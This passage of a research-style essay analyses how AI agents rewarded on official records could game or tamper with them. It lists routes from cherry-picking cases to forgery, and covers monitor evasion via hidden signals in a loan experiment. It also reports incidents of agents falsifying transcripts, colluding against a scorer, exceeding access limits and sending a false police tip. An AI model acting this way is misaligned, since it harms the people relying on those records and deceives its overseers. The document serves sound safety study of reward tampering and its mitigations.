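where $\Delta f$ is the increase in leniency and $F(T)$ is the share of eventual discoveries that have happened by then. If $p = 0.5$ and the agent raises $f$ by 0.2, it gains 0.10 per kitchen. With $q = 0.3$ and $K = 1$, a developer who waits for every discovery deducts 0.30 on average, so the influence doesn't pay. But if discovery takes two years on average, with an exponential lag, and the developer computes the reward after six months, only 22% of the discoveries count. The average deduction is then 0.07, and the influence pays.

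A human adviser might avoid trying to influence the recorder for fear of what auditors could find later. But a penalty that arrives after training ends can't change the agent's weights, so it deters the agent only if the agent already cares about such consequences.

### Six ways to improve the record alone

An agent can raise its score without better work in at least six ways, listed here roughly from the most defensible to the least.

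| Route | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy cases | Turning away claimants with weak appeals | Likely failures never enter the records |
| Settling before judgment | Accepting a poor offer on a claim that would probably lose | Likely failures end without a ruling |
| Timing | Seeking adjournments in a client's new criminal case | A conviction comes too late to count as reoffending |
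| Reclassification | Getting officials to treat an offence as a breach of a court order | The failure goes under a heading that the measure leaves out |
| Pressure | Filing complaints against an inspector until a kitchen passes | The recorder gives in |
| Falsification | Inventing a medical letter or altering a database entry | A failure becomes a recorded success |

An agent can raise its win rate a lot by choosing its cases. Suppose 50 claimants have strong appeals that the agent would win 80% of the time, and another 50 have weak ones that it would win 40% of the time. If it takes only the strong appeals, its win rate rises from 60% to 80%, although 20 of the people it turned away would have won with its help. Settling can have a similar effect. Suppose that out of 100 debt claims, the agent would win 60 at trial and lose 40. If it settles 30 of those 40 for small sums, it wins 60 of the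 remaining 70, and its win rate is 86% if its developer leaves out settlements.

Each of these choices can also be right for the client. A claimant with a hopeless appeal may be better off not filing it, and a modest settlement can be worth more than a probable defeat. An auditor who examines one case may therefore find nothing wrong, and would have to look for patterns across many. A forged letter is easier to detect, because a phone call to the consultant can expose it.

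Training is also most likely to reinforce the milder routes, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the agent tries. An agent that requests adjournments in one case out of ten will do so many times during training, while one that would forge a letter once in 100,000 cases might never do so. However, language models are trained on text about bribery and forgery, so a capable one could plan either without practice.

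### Persuading a tribunal is the agent's job

In the kitchen example, influencing the recorder looks improper by definition, because the agent is supposed to make kitchens safe. But in a benefit appeal, entitlement depends on the claimant's health and the law, and the agent can't change either. Nearly everything useful it does for the claimant therefore works by changing what the tribunal believes.

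Suppose 100 people appeal, of whom 60 are entitled to the benefit. The table shows four invented possibilities.

| What the agent does | Entitled claimants who win | Others who win | Total wins | Wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 50 | 26 |
| Finds real evidence | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 62 | 14 |
| Writes more persuasively | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 60 | 24 |
| Invents evidence | 42 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 62 | 38 |

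An agent earns the same reward for finding real evidence as for inventing it, but real evidence nearly halves the number of wrong rulings, while invented evidence raises it by almost half. In the formula, real evidence raises $s$ and invented evidence raises $f$. Persuasive writing raises both equally, so it does not help the tribunal tell good claims from bad ones. It prevents a few errors here only because most of the claimants are entitled.

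One way to judge whether an influence on the recorder is acceptable is to ask whether it works better for true claims than for false ones. A developer can rarely apply this test directly, because nobody has a list of which claims were true. Legal systems mostly regulate the method instead. A lawyer may argue a weak case as well as possible, but may not knowingly submit false evidence, bribe a judge or threaten a witness. These rules are easier to enforce, and they usually forbid the methods that help false claims most.

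An agent might learn which phrases make tribunal members sympathetic, or which true facts it can leave out without breaking a disclosure rule. Its submission could then mislead the tribunal even if every sentence were accurate. The harm depends partly on the other side, because a department with an equally good agent could point out what was missing. If only one side has such an agent, arguments that look sound could by themselves raise $f$. A developer who forbids only lies would still reward this kind of advocacy, and probably has to decide before training begins how much of it to accept.

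### Reward tampering in causal diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse such incentives. In these diagrams, points represent the agent's decisions, the reward and other variables, and arrows show which can affect which. An agent can have an "instrumental goal" to influence a variable, meaning that it does so to get reward, only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision through that variable to the reward.

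For the kitchen agent, one chain runs through safety:

$$A \to Y \to Z \to R$$

Another runs through the inspector's accuracy, $\Theta$:

$$A \to \Theta \to Z \to R$$

The developer wants the agent to use only the chain through $Y$, but a standard reinforcement learning agent maximises $R$ by whichever chain works.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, or interferes with how people update it. Here, that includes altering the resolver. In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the program intact but feeds it misleading information. Improper influence on the recorder is input tampering, because the resolver correctly reads a record that is wrong.

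A small grid illustrates both problems. The agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the agent can step on tiles that control how much each object is worth. A standard agent does best by making rocks as valuable as diamonds and then collecting both. In another version, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to that view, like taping small pictures over a camera lens, and it earns the most reward by covering the whole view with them and going to the goal.

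Everitt and colleagues' definition of input tampering allows for some legitimate influence. A robot changes what its camera sees whenever it turns its head, so they count a change as tampering only if it takes the relationship between the world and the observation outside its "intended range". A tribunal's designers intended to allow honest advocacy but not forgery. The definition doesn't settle the cases in between, because someone still has to choose the range.

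The diagrams can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present. If no chain of arrows passes through the recorder, the agent has no reason to influence it, as when a developer trains a forecaster on events that have already resolved. If one does, the agent might still gain nothing from it, for example because the inspector ignores everything the agent says.

An agent can also distort an official record without losing its own accurate information. If an agent and its reward program share a camera, covering the lens blinds the agent too, which discourages tampering. Everitt and colleagues note that the incentive to tamper is stronger when the two use different observations. An appeals agent, for example, can keep an accurate case file for its own use while the tribunal, and therefore the developer, sees something else.

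A remedy that stops an agent from tampering with its reward function may not stop it from tampering with the information that function uses. If an agent judges its plans by its present reward function, then under certain assumptions it has no reason to change future versions of that function. But if the function counts favourable rulings, the agent can still have a reason to mislead the tribunal.

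Their analysis leaves out ordinary gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly chosen reward without interfering with the measurement, for example by choosing easy cases. Gaming may not stay this mild, though. Anthropic has studied, in a controlled setting, how it can develop into more worrying behaviour.

### Christiano on reported crime and Byrnes on Spanish exams

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano worried that machine learning would be better at reaching goals that are easy to measure than the goals people really have. One of his examples contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime. An AI system rewarded for lower crime figures could deter burglars or discourage victims from calling the police, and either would lower the figures.

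Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asks why people wouldn't notice and correct this. One reason is that a police chief who stopped minimising reported crime would probably see the figure rise and suffer for it professionally. The evidence would also be ambiguous, because the measures everyone watches would be improving. A developer of legal agents could face the same pressure if customers compared win rates and a competitor's agent was less scrupulous.

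Clarke also argues that tampering with measurements may be harder to detect when AI does it than when people do. People tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, a police system for tracking crime. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains. Shah thought an AI that replaces one official shouldn't make tampering much harder to find, although one that replaces a whole institution might. Clarke mostly accepted this. The distinction matters for official records because institutions catch much misconduct through colleagues who disagree, keep their own notes or complain. If one model prepared the application, checked it and entered the result, there would be no colleagues to do this.

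In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes criticises the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton propose. Byrnes suggests that an agent rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. It might also acquire money, make copies of itself to help, and resist being switched off. An agent told to improve someone's fitness could force them to exercise.

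Byrnes objects that letting users adjust the reward through feedback helps only if at least one available reward is safe, and argues that none is. An agent could also coerce the user into giving good feedback, so the user would be another recorder that the agent could influence.

Developers usually respond to a badly behaved agent by switching it off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work for a while and then fail, because a sufficiently capable agent will anticipate the correction and hide its behaviour. Slow official records make correction harder even for much weaker agents. If each ruling takes 37 weeks, the developer may need most of a year to see the effect of one change.

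Byrnes's argument is about future agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Byrnes accepts that today's language models get most of their tendencies from imitating human text, and that their apparent kindness is therefore some evidence of how they will act. So the argument gives little reason to expect a current model trained on a few thousand tribunal rulings to start threatening judges, but more reason to worry about systems that learn continually from records over many years.

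### Does being scored by a record make an agent want the record?

One reply to these arguments is that official records are public and open to challenge. A losing party can appeal, a journalist can compare a restaurant's inspection report with its kitchen, and an auditor can look up the original file. Often no one challenges a chatbot that misleads its rater.

This protection works only when someone has the information, money and motive to object. Nearly all county court judgments are default judgments, so an agent that filed false debt claims would often meet no opposition. Tax returns and medical files aren't public, so few outsiders could spot a false entry. Even a successful challenge may come after the developer has rewarded the agent.

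Another reply is that reward shapes an agent during training, but the agent may not come to want reward. Byrnes makes a version of this point with addictive drugs, which many people avoid because they expect to get addicted, even though taking them would be highly rewarding. An agent rewarded for favourable rulings might come to care about the rulings, about claimants getting what they are owed, or about writing thorough submissions. All three coincide with reward unless the agent has a chance to win dishonestly, so training may not distinguish between them.

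*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is trying to please its grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. If the model is trying to please its grader, the two copies should write code in different styles.

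The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. If the copy that believes graders reward the style uses it in 80% of programs and the other copy in 30%, the difference is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The invented articles could make a style more common merely by mentioning it, but comparing two copies should largely cancel out that effect.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of an OpenAI model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero, so the model hadn't just become more obedient in general.

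The researchers also tested honesty in a scenario called Log Falsification, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The model's beliefs about what graders rewarded had only a slight effect on how honestly an early version behaved, but a large effect on a late version. Of the published evidence covered here, this comes closest to an agent falsifying an official record because it expects a reward, although the reports were fictional and the researchers had deliberately given the model its beliefs about grading.

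One check used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. On one coding style, its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model trained this way changed much less, consistent with its trainers' view that it had learned the habit less deeply.

These results weaken the reply without refuting it. Being scored didn't make the early version care much about its grader, but further training made the model care more. The effect can also help developers, since a model that believes honesty earns reward may behave honestly. But the model might stop being honest when it believes nobody is checking, and most official records are unlikely to be audited.

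### What AI agents have done so far

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

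The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. This fits the formula at $p = 0$, where honest effort earns nothing. The formula explains less well why some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do that.

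The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers. Many therefore looked for ways to alter those transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. This is the clearest real example of agents working on the record instead of the task, but the transcripts were OpenAI's own logs, and the agents were taking a test.

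Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude models taking actions they should not have taken on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. Some models worked around restrictions to reach data, and one submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal.

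Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the tip, was instructed to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited several kinds of action, including entering personal data, but did not prohibit submitting forms. In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators.

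That tip shows that an agent can put false information into an institution's files even when it isn't seeking a better record, since no reward depended on what the police did with the tip. The police filter worked, but the police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the submission (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). If a tip like that had earned a reward, two months would have been enough time for training to reinforce the behaviour.

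Neither these cases nor a much larger search by Anthropic shows an agent altering an institution's record to earn a training reward. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan found no other cases as severe. But the scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that misled an official in an ordinary-looking letter. In a separate set of case studies on misaligned behaviour, Anthropic also mentions an agent altering records, but the motives it describes include protecting another model and steering a human coworker, not earning reward by changing an institution's record.

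The lack of a known case of an agent influencing the recorder is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because few agents have had the opportunity. Published experiments that trained models on real outcomes mostly involved forecasting, where the model couldn't affect the result, and those that let agents act over long periods mostly used simulators. Training an agent on its own live appeals would give it an opportunity that almost no agent in the published research has had.

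## How people and organisations behave when paid by an official record

For decades, people have been rewarded according to official records. Police commanders answer for crime figures, governments pay companies according to reconviction rates, and bettors win or lose money depending on what a map or a news report shows. Some of these people have falsified records, and others have neglected work that wouldn't show up in the figures soon enough.

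### Why monitoring favours routine arrests

In 1994 Bill Bratton, New York's police commissioner, introduced Compstat, a system in which senior officers regularly question local commanders about the crime figures for their areas. Many other US police departments adopted it. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) models how such monitoring changes officers' behaviour.

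The officer can shirk, do guaranteed work or do long-term work. Guaranteed work, such as arresting people for carrying drugs, always produces a visible result. Long-term work, such as investigating a complex case or building trust in a neighbourhood, succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves nothing to show. A supervisor checks with probability $m$ and imposes a penalty $z$ if there is no result. Since a stalled investigation looks the same as shirking, the penalty applies to both. The officer's expected payoffs are

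$$\text{shirking: } y_s - mz \qquad \text{long-term: } y_l - (1-p)mz \qquad \text{guaranteed: } y_g$$

Suppose long-term work is worth 5 to the officer before any penalty and guaranteed work is worth 3. If long-term work succeeds 40% of the time and the penalty is 10, its payoff is $5 - 6m$, where $m$ is the chance of monitoring. This is less than the payoff from guaranteed work once $m$ passes one third. The table assumes that shirking is worth 6.

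| Chance of monitoring | Shirking | Long-term work | Guaranteed work | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | Shirking |
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | Shirking |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | Long-term work |
| 40% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | Guaranteed work |

The officer does long-term work only if the supervisor monitors between 25% and 33% of the time. If shirking is worth 7, no amount of monitoring produces long-term work, because the officer switches directly from shirking to guaranteed work at 40%. Dedication helps, but an officer under constant monitoring would have to value long-term work at more than 9 to keep doing it.

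Falsifying data is also a guaranteed way to improve the figures. When police record a serious crime as a minor one, that week's figures improve, and any investigation by journalists or officials usually comes much later.

### What happened when police departments adopted Compstat

Eckhouse tested the model on 47 large US cities from 1990 to 2013, taking the dates when each adopted Compstat or a similar system from newspapers and police websites. The analysis compares each city before and after adoption, and allows for changes that affected all the cities in the same year.

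Outside New York, departments made at least 3,500 more minor arrests per city per year after adoption, about 12% of the median city's total. Including New York raises the estimate to over 20,000, mainly because its police force is so large. Minor offences' share of all arrests rose by about one percentage point with or without New York.

Manipulation is harder to measure because the published figures are the manipulated ones. Eckhouse uses rape reports that police classify as "unfounded", meaning they concluded that no crime had happened. Police can misuse this category for rape because many people wrongly believe that false reports are common. When departments adopted Compstat, the share of rape reports classified as unfounded rose by 1.9 percentage points, from an average of 6.8%. Some reports are false, but there is no obvious reason for their share to rise just when a department adopts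 Compstat.

Better record-keeping could also have raised the share, so Eckhouse repeated the test on car thefts and homicides. Neither showed a statistically significant change. This supports the manipulation explanation, though less strongly than Eckhouse suggests. Eckhouse describes the estimates for these crimes as an order of magnitude smaller than those for rape, but they are between a fifth and just under half the size.

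The test can't detect other kinds of manipulation. In 2002, New York police recorded a series of sexual assaults as trespassing and other misdemeanours. Nobody noticed the pattern until the attacker confessed and a detective looked through the precinct's old complaints. In Los Angeles, journalists found nearly 1,200 violent crimes that police had misclassified as minor.

Eckhouse found no fall in serious crime from Compstat, which is meant to reduce it. The estimated effect was close to zero, with a standard error of about 3,200 crimes per city per year. In a city with 50,000 serious crimes a year, a 10% fall would be within the margin of error.

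Other researchers have found that crime fell. *More Police, Managed More Effectively, Really Can Reduce Crime* (Route Fifty, 2015) reports an estimate by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, that crime is about 10% lower in cities with such a system. Pasha, Kroll and Ash found some reduction in small and medium-sized cities, but also signs that crime in those cities was already following a different trend before they adopted the system. They also found more arrests of Black people, especially juveniles. Reported falls are less convincing because police can lower recorded crime without reducing actual crime, but the Brennan Center's estimate also holds for homicides, which are hard to hide.

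Eckhouse's causal claim is plausible but not certain, because cities did not adopt Compstat at random. A new mayor, for example, might have brought in both Compstat and tougher policing. But Eckhouse found no systematic trend in crime before adoption, and local news reports mostly treated the system as a routine technical upgrade. The method also compares late adopters partly with early adopters, which can bias the estimates if Compstat's effects grow over time. The rise in minor arrests is the most secure result, because arrest counts directly measure what police did.

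### Bets that depended on a map and a news report

By 15 November 2025, gamblers on Polymarket had bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad. Polymarket settled the bet using an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance, and the edit was removed after the bet resolved. Some winners stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%, having paid about 0.3 cents for each share worth a dollar.

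The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an unauthorised edit to its Ukraine war map and that the edit was gone before work began on 16 November. The statement doesn't mention betting. It dates the edit to the night of 15–16 November in Washington, while 404 Media puts it before dawn on the 15th. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that the institute removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November. An unnamed source told the magazine that the institute had fired someone, but the institute did not confirm this.

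None of these accounts shows that the person who made the edit had placed a bet or taken money from someone who had. The motive is a reasonable inference from the timing, since there was no sign that Russian troops had made the advance.

In March 2026, gamblers tried to get a news report changed. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, had reported that an Iranian missile hit open ground near Beit Shemesh on 10 March, injuring nobody. Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count. Anyone who had bet "no" would benefit if Fabian wrote instead that the explosion came from the debris of an intercepted missile.

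Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me*, describes what followed. People first emailed Fabian politely to ask for a correction. Someone then circulated a forged screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree to the correction, and a gambler offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian. Finally, a man calling himself Haim sent death threats, mentioned Fabian's family and said the report would cost him and others $900,000. Fabian went to the police and left the report unchanged. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

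The motive is much clearer here than in the map case, because the sender stated it and journalists at another newspaper saw the messages. But nobody has publicly confirmed who Haim was or whether he had really bet that much. What exploded is also uncertain. Fabian was confident that it was a warhead, but the Israeli military didn't mention a strike in its daily report.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) reports that about $200,000 was at stake when 10 March ended. Gamblers bet another $7 million over the following days, while holders of a cryptocurrency token prepared to settle the dispute by vote. By then nobody could change whether a missile had landed, so the only ways to affect the result were to change the evidence or sway the voters.

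Fabian considered giving in to the gamblers because the detail hardly mattered to anyone else, but he expected them to come back with more demands. Other reporters might give in. A recorder may have little reason to defend a minor entry, even when someone else stands to win or lose a lot of money on it.

### Paying probation companies for fewer reoffenders

From 2015, the Ministry of Justice paid 21 companies in England and Wales to supervise low- and medium-risk offenders. Most of the money was a fee for services, but some depended on proven reoffending. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into changes to community rehabilitation company contracts* puts the reoffending-based payments at up to 18% of the total over the life of the contracts, with the yearly share rising from 6% in 2015-16 to 28% in 2020-21.

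The ministry measured the share of people who reoffended and the average number of new offences per reoffender, and compared both with figures for 2011. The record took about two years to arrive, and the first annual results came out in January 2018, almost three years after the companies took over.

The National Audit Office's main review of the scheme, *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019), concluded that payment by results was badly suited to probation. Only six of the 21 companies achieved a statistically significant fall in the share of reoffenders in every group measured. Nineteen of the 21 had a significant rise in offences per reoffender in 2016-17.

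National figures show why the second measure, the number of offences per reoffender, mattered. Between 2011 and early 2017, the share of offenders who reoffended fell from 30.6% to 28.1%, but the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%. As a result, the average number of reoffences across all offenders rose by about 12%. A payment based only on the first measure would have rewarded this as an improvement. Much of the change was outside the companies' control, because a growing share of offenders had long criminal records and the national figures include people the companies never supervised.

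The auditors mainly complained about neglected work, not falsified convictions. The companies invested too little, and staff often supervised people by telephone, so they missed signs of growing risk. Courts could order activities meant to help an offender change, but these were of poor quality. The ministry paid no separate fee for them, assuming that the companies would recover the cost later through lower reoffending.

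Payment by results wasn't the only reason. The companies got between 16% and 48% less paid work than expected, and their costs were much harder to cut than the ministry had assumed. By March 2018 they forecast losses of £294 million, although they had expected £269 million in profit when they bid. A company short of money has little reason to pay for help today that may earn a bonus in two years, especially when housing, health services and the courts also affect the result.

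Under the 2011 baseline, the companies owed £9.3 million for the first annual results. The ministry then replaced the baseline for the number of offences with figures from 2015-16 for all but one company, and the same results led to payments of £4.9 million to the companies instead. Merseyside's company kept the old baseline, which suited it better because its figures had improved in 2015-16. The ministry argued that the 2011 baseline penalised companies for trends that had begun before they took over. That may be fair, but the ministry made the change while negotiating with companies that might otherwise have collapsed.

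The ministry ended the contracts early and abandoned payment by results. But the National Audit Office's *Government must actively manage plan to boost weak probation service performance* found that the probation service's performance had worsened after it returned to public ownership.

### The Peterborough social impact bond

An earlier scheme at Peterborough prison went better. In 2010, private investors and charitable foundations paid for a service to help men leaving the prison after sentences of less than a year. The men could choose whether to take part, and caseworkers and volunteers supported them for up to 12 months according to their needs.

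The government agreed to repay investors in the Peterborough social impact bond, with a return, if men from HMP Peterborough had sufficiently fewer reconvictions than similar men from other prisons. The Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough* gives the required reduction as 10% for an early payment on either group of about a thousand prisoners, or 7.5% for the two groups together. An independent assessor found reductions of 8.4% and 9.7%, or 9.0% combined. Seven years after the launch, the investors got their money back plus 3% a year, according to Civil Society's *Peterborough social impact bond investors repaid in full* (2017).

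Several features made the result hard to game. The service's staff did not decide who was convicted. Everyone who left the prison after a short sentence counted, including men who refused help, so turning away difficult cases would not have improved the score. The assessors counted every reconviction, not just whether each man had reoffended, so the service could still improve its score by helping someone after a first new offence. The comparison group also came from the same period, whereas the probation companies were measured against a fixed baseline.

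The men probably did reoffend less, but the evidence is weaker than the payment suggests. Dorsett (2017), in *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, reports that a second team could not reproduce the first result and found a reduction of 2.6% instead of 8.4%. The difference was not statistically significant, but if the payment had used the lower estimate, the combined reduction would have been about 6% and the investors would have received nothing. In a separate analysis, changing the rule for who counted as a Peterborough prisoner moved the estimate for the second group from 6.7% to 12.7%. The organisers also chose Peterborough deliberately (Straight Statistics, *Peterborough Prison*), so matching may have missed differences between its prisoners and others.

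The reviewers recommended a new rule for who was counted, but only for the second group, and left the published first result unchanged. This gave the investors and the ministry less room to argue for whichever rule paid them more.

The pilot switched to an ordinary fee for its third group because the national probation scheme was about to cover the same prisoners. The ministry had begun that reform in 2013, before the first Peterborough results came out in August 2014. It then gave the probation companies a fixed baseline and made their income depend on the results. At Peterborough, outside investors had paid for the work in advance and could wait years for their money.

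### When the debtor's statistics office keeps the record

After defaulting on its debts, Argentina issued securities in 2005 and 2010 that paid investors extra if its economy grew fast enough. *Palladian Partners v Argentina* (Picken, 2023), a judgment of the English High Court, describes the terms. Investors were paid only if both the level and the growth of real GDP exceeded figures in a table, and total payments were capped. The contract defined GDP as the figure "published by INDEC", Argentina's national statistics office, so what the government owed depended on a record made by one of its own institutions.

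For 2013, the table implies a growth threshold of about 3.22%. In August and September 2013, the economy ministry budgeted for a payment, using projections in 1993 prices. In March 2014, INDEC switched to 2004 prices and stopped publishing the old series. Growth in the new series was 2.93%, and the government decided it owed nothing.

Investors alleged that Argentina had produced the new figures in bad faith. Picken ruled for them without deciding whether it had. The terms included an adjustment for a change of base year, and he accepted the investors' reading of it, under which a payment was due. 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities* (2024) puts the award at €1.33 billion and reports that the Court of Appeal upheld it. The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, but the investors were still unpaid in 2026, according to City AM's *Burford Capital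 shares crash after US court overturns $16bn Argentina ruling*.

There is an innocent explanation for the change, although its timing looks suspicious. International guidance recommends updating the base year at least every ten years, and Argentina's was twenty years old. The International Monetary Fund had been demanding the change since 2011, formally censured Argentina in February 2013 and threatened further penalties. It also believed that the old method overstated GDP. Overstated growth would tend to increase what Argentina owed, and the country had paid about $10 billion on the securities. If officials had been manipulating the figures before 2013, they were probably not trying to avoid these payments.

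The contract anticipated a change of base year, but the parties still spent years in court over what the adjustment meant. INDEC had by then stopped measuring GDP in the old prices, so there was no official 2013 figure in the old series to settle the dispute. The investors would have been in a stronger position if the contract had required INDEC to publish both series for a few years after any change.

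### What carries over to AI agents

Eckhouse's model assumes only that an officer prefers a higher payoff, so it also applies to an agent that training pushes towards higher reward. For example, if a developer counts unfinished appeals as failures, an agent that is still building a difficult medical case gets the same score as one that did nothing. But the developer has an advantage over a police supervisor, because it can read the agent's transcripts to see whether the agent is working on a stalled case or ignoring it. This works as long as the agent can't alter the transcripts.

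A model doesn't face the probation companies' shortage of money, because it has no wages to pay before an outcome is recorded. The delay does make it harder to train.

Recorders have the same weaknesses whether a person or an agent approaches them. The gamblers who wrote to Fabian had to spend time writing, and those who made threats risked prosecution. An agent could send a polite request for a correction in every case it handles, with almost no effort. Most officials would see nothing unusual in one such request. Training would reinforce the wording that most often gets a record changed, whether or not the original was wrong.

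The Peterborough scheme's good record may not fully carry over to AI agents. The scheme made a single payment based on outcomes for about two thousand prisoners, and the money went to investors, not to the caseworkers. Reinforcement learning can reward an agent for each case and reinforce whatever worked, which creates much stronger pressure to find flaws in the measure. A developer can still copy the scheme's main protections by counting every case assigned to the agent, including those it turns away, and comparing them with similar cases from the same period.

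*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) advises designers to ask who can change the data, including administrators as well as the people being measured. For an AI agent, the administrator is the developer, who chooses the baseline, the scoring date and the resolver. A developer whose product scores badly has much the same reason to revise these choices as the Ministry of Justice had when its probation companies were about to fail.

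## Training methods and institutional safeguards that limit influence on the recorder

The most direct way to stop training from rewarding influence on a tribunal is to leave its rulings out of the reward. A developer who still wants to use rulings can choose ones the agent couldn't have affected, check a sample of the others, or rely on institutions whose records are hard to influence.

### Approving each step

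Under MONA, the method described earlier, an adviser approves each step before anyone knows the ruling, and later rewards don't count toward that step. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to show that the agent can then gain only by controlling the present state, the immediate reward and the adviser's approval. An agent handling appeals would have no incentive to win over the tribunal in ways the adviser doesn't value, but it would still have an incentive to mislead the adviser.

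Their loan experiment tested the method on a trick that the overseer couldn't see. A language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the right decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so knowing the nationality allowed more accurate decisions. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

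With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor almost never objected. The agent had learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It presented a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but wrote that the same finances needed "careful consideration" when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's decisions became much worse. The MONA agent's decisions barely changed, and it scored about as well as it could without using the nationality.

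In another experiment, an agent on a small grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the original team's published data to report that an ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

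The overseer in that result had perfect foresight. Heath also tried replacing it with a trained classifier. The best version again produced no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely accomplishes anything will also rarely cheat. The low success rate is weak evidence that learned approval works badly, because Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps and the original for about a million.

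An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise, but it can still outperform the overseer, because recognising a good submission is easier than writing one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if an expert's approval correctly reflects how well the expert would do after each possible action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

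The adviser still has to notice cheating that takes a single step, such as forging a letter. A developer can make steps smaller so that each is easier to judge, but then there are more of them to judge.

The adviser must also approve a step for the right reason. An adviser who only predicts rulings will approve a misleading letter whenever they expect it to fool the tribunal. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar failure when they based approval on the decisions of a frozen model that read a rewritten loan application. The agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the rewrite.

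In January 2025, "MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" advised that developers probably didn't need MONA yet and should rely on better monitoring. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face eighteen months later, and the advice now looks less safe.

### Scoring an action the agent didn't take

An agent could also raise its approval by getting the overseer to score more generously. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove this incentive. At each step, the agent's policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out the first and the overseer scores the second. Training uses the score only to adjust the probability of that second action.

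Suppose an agent can either ask an adviser a useful question, worth 1, or flatter the adviser, worth 0. Flattery adds 10 to whatever score the adviser gives next. If the adviser scores the action the agent took, flattery gets 10 and the question gets 1. With decoupled approval, the scores are as follows.

| Action the agent took | Score if the adviser judges the question | Score if the adviser judges flattery |
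|---|---|---|
| Useful question | 1 | 0 |
| Flattery | 11 | 10 |

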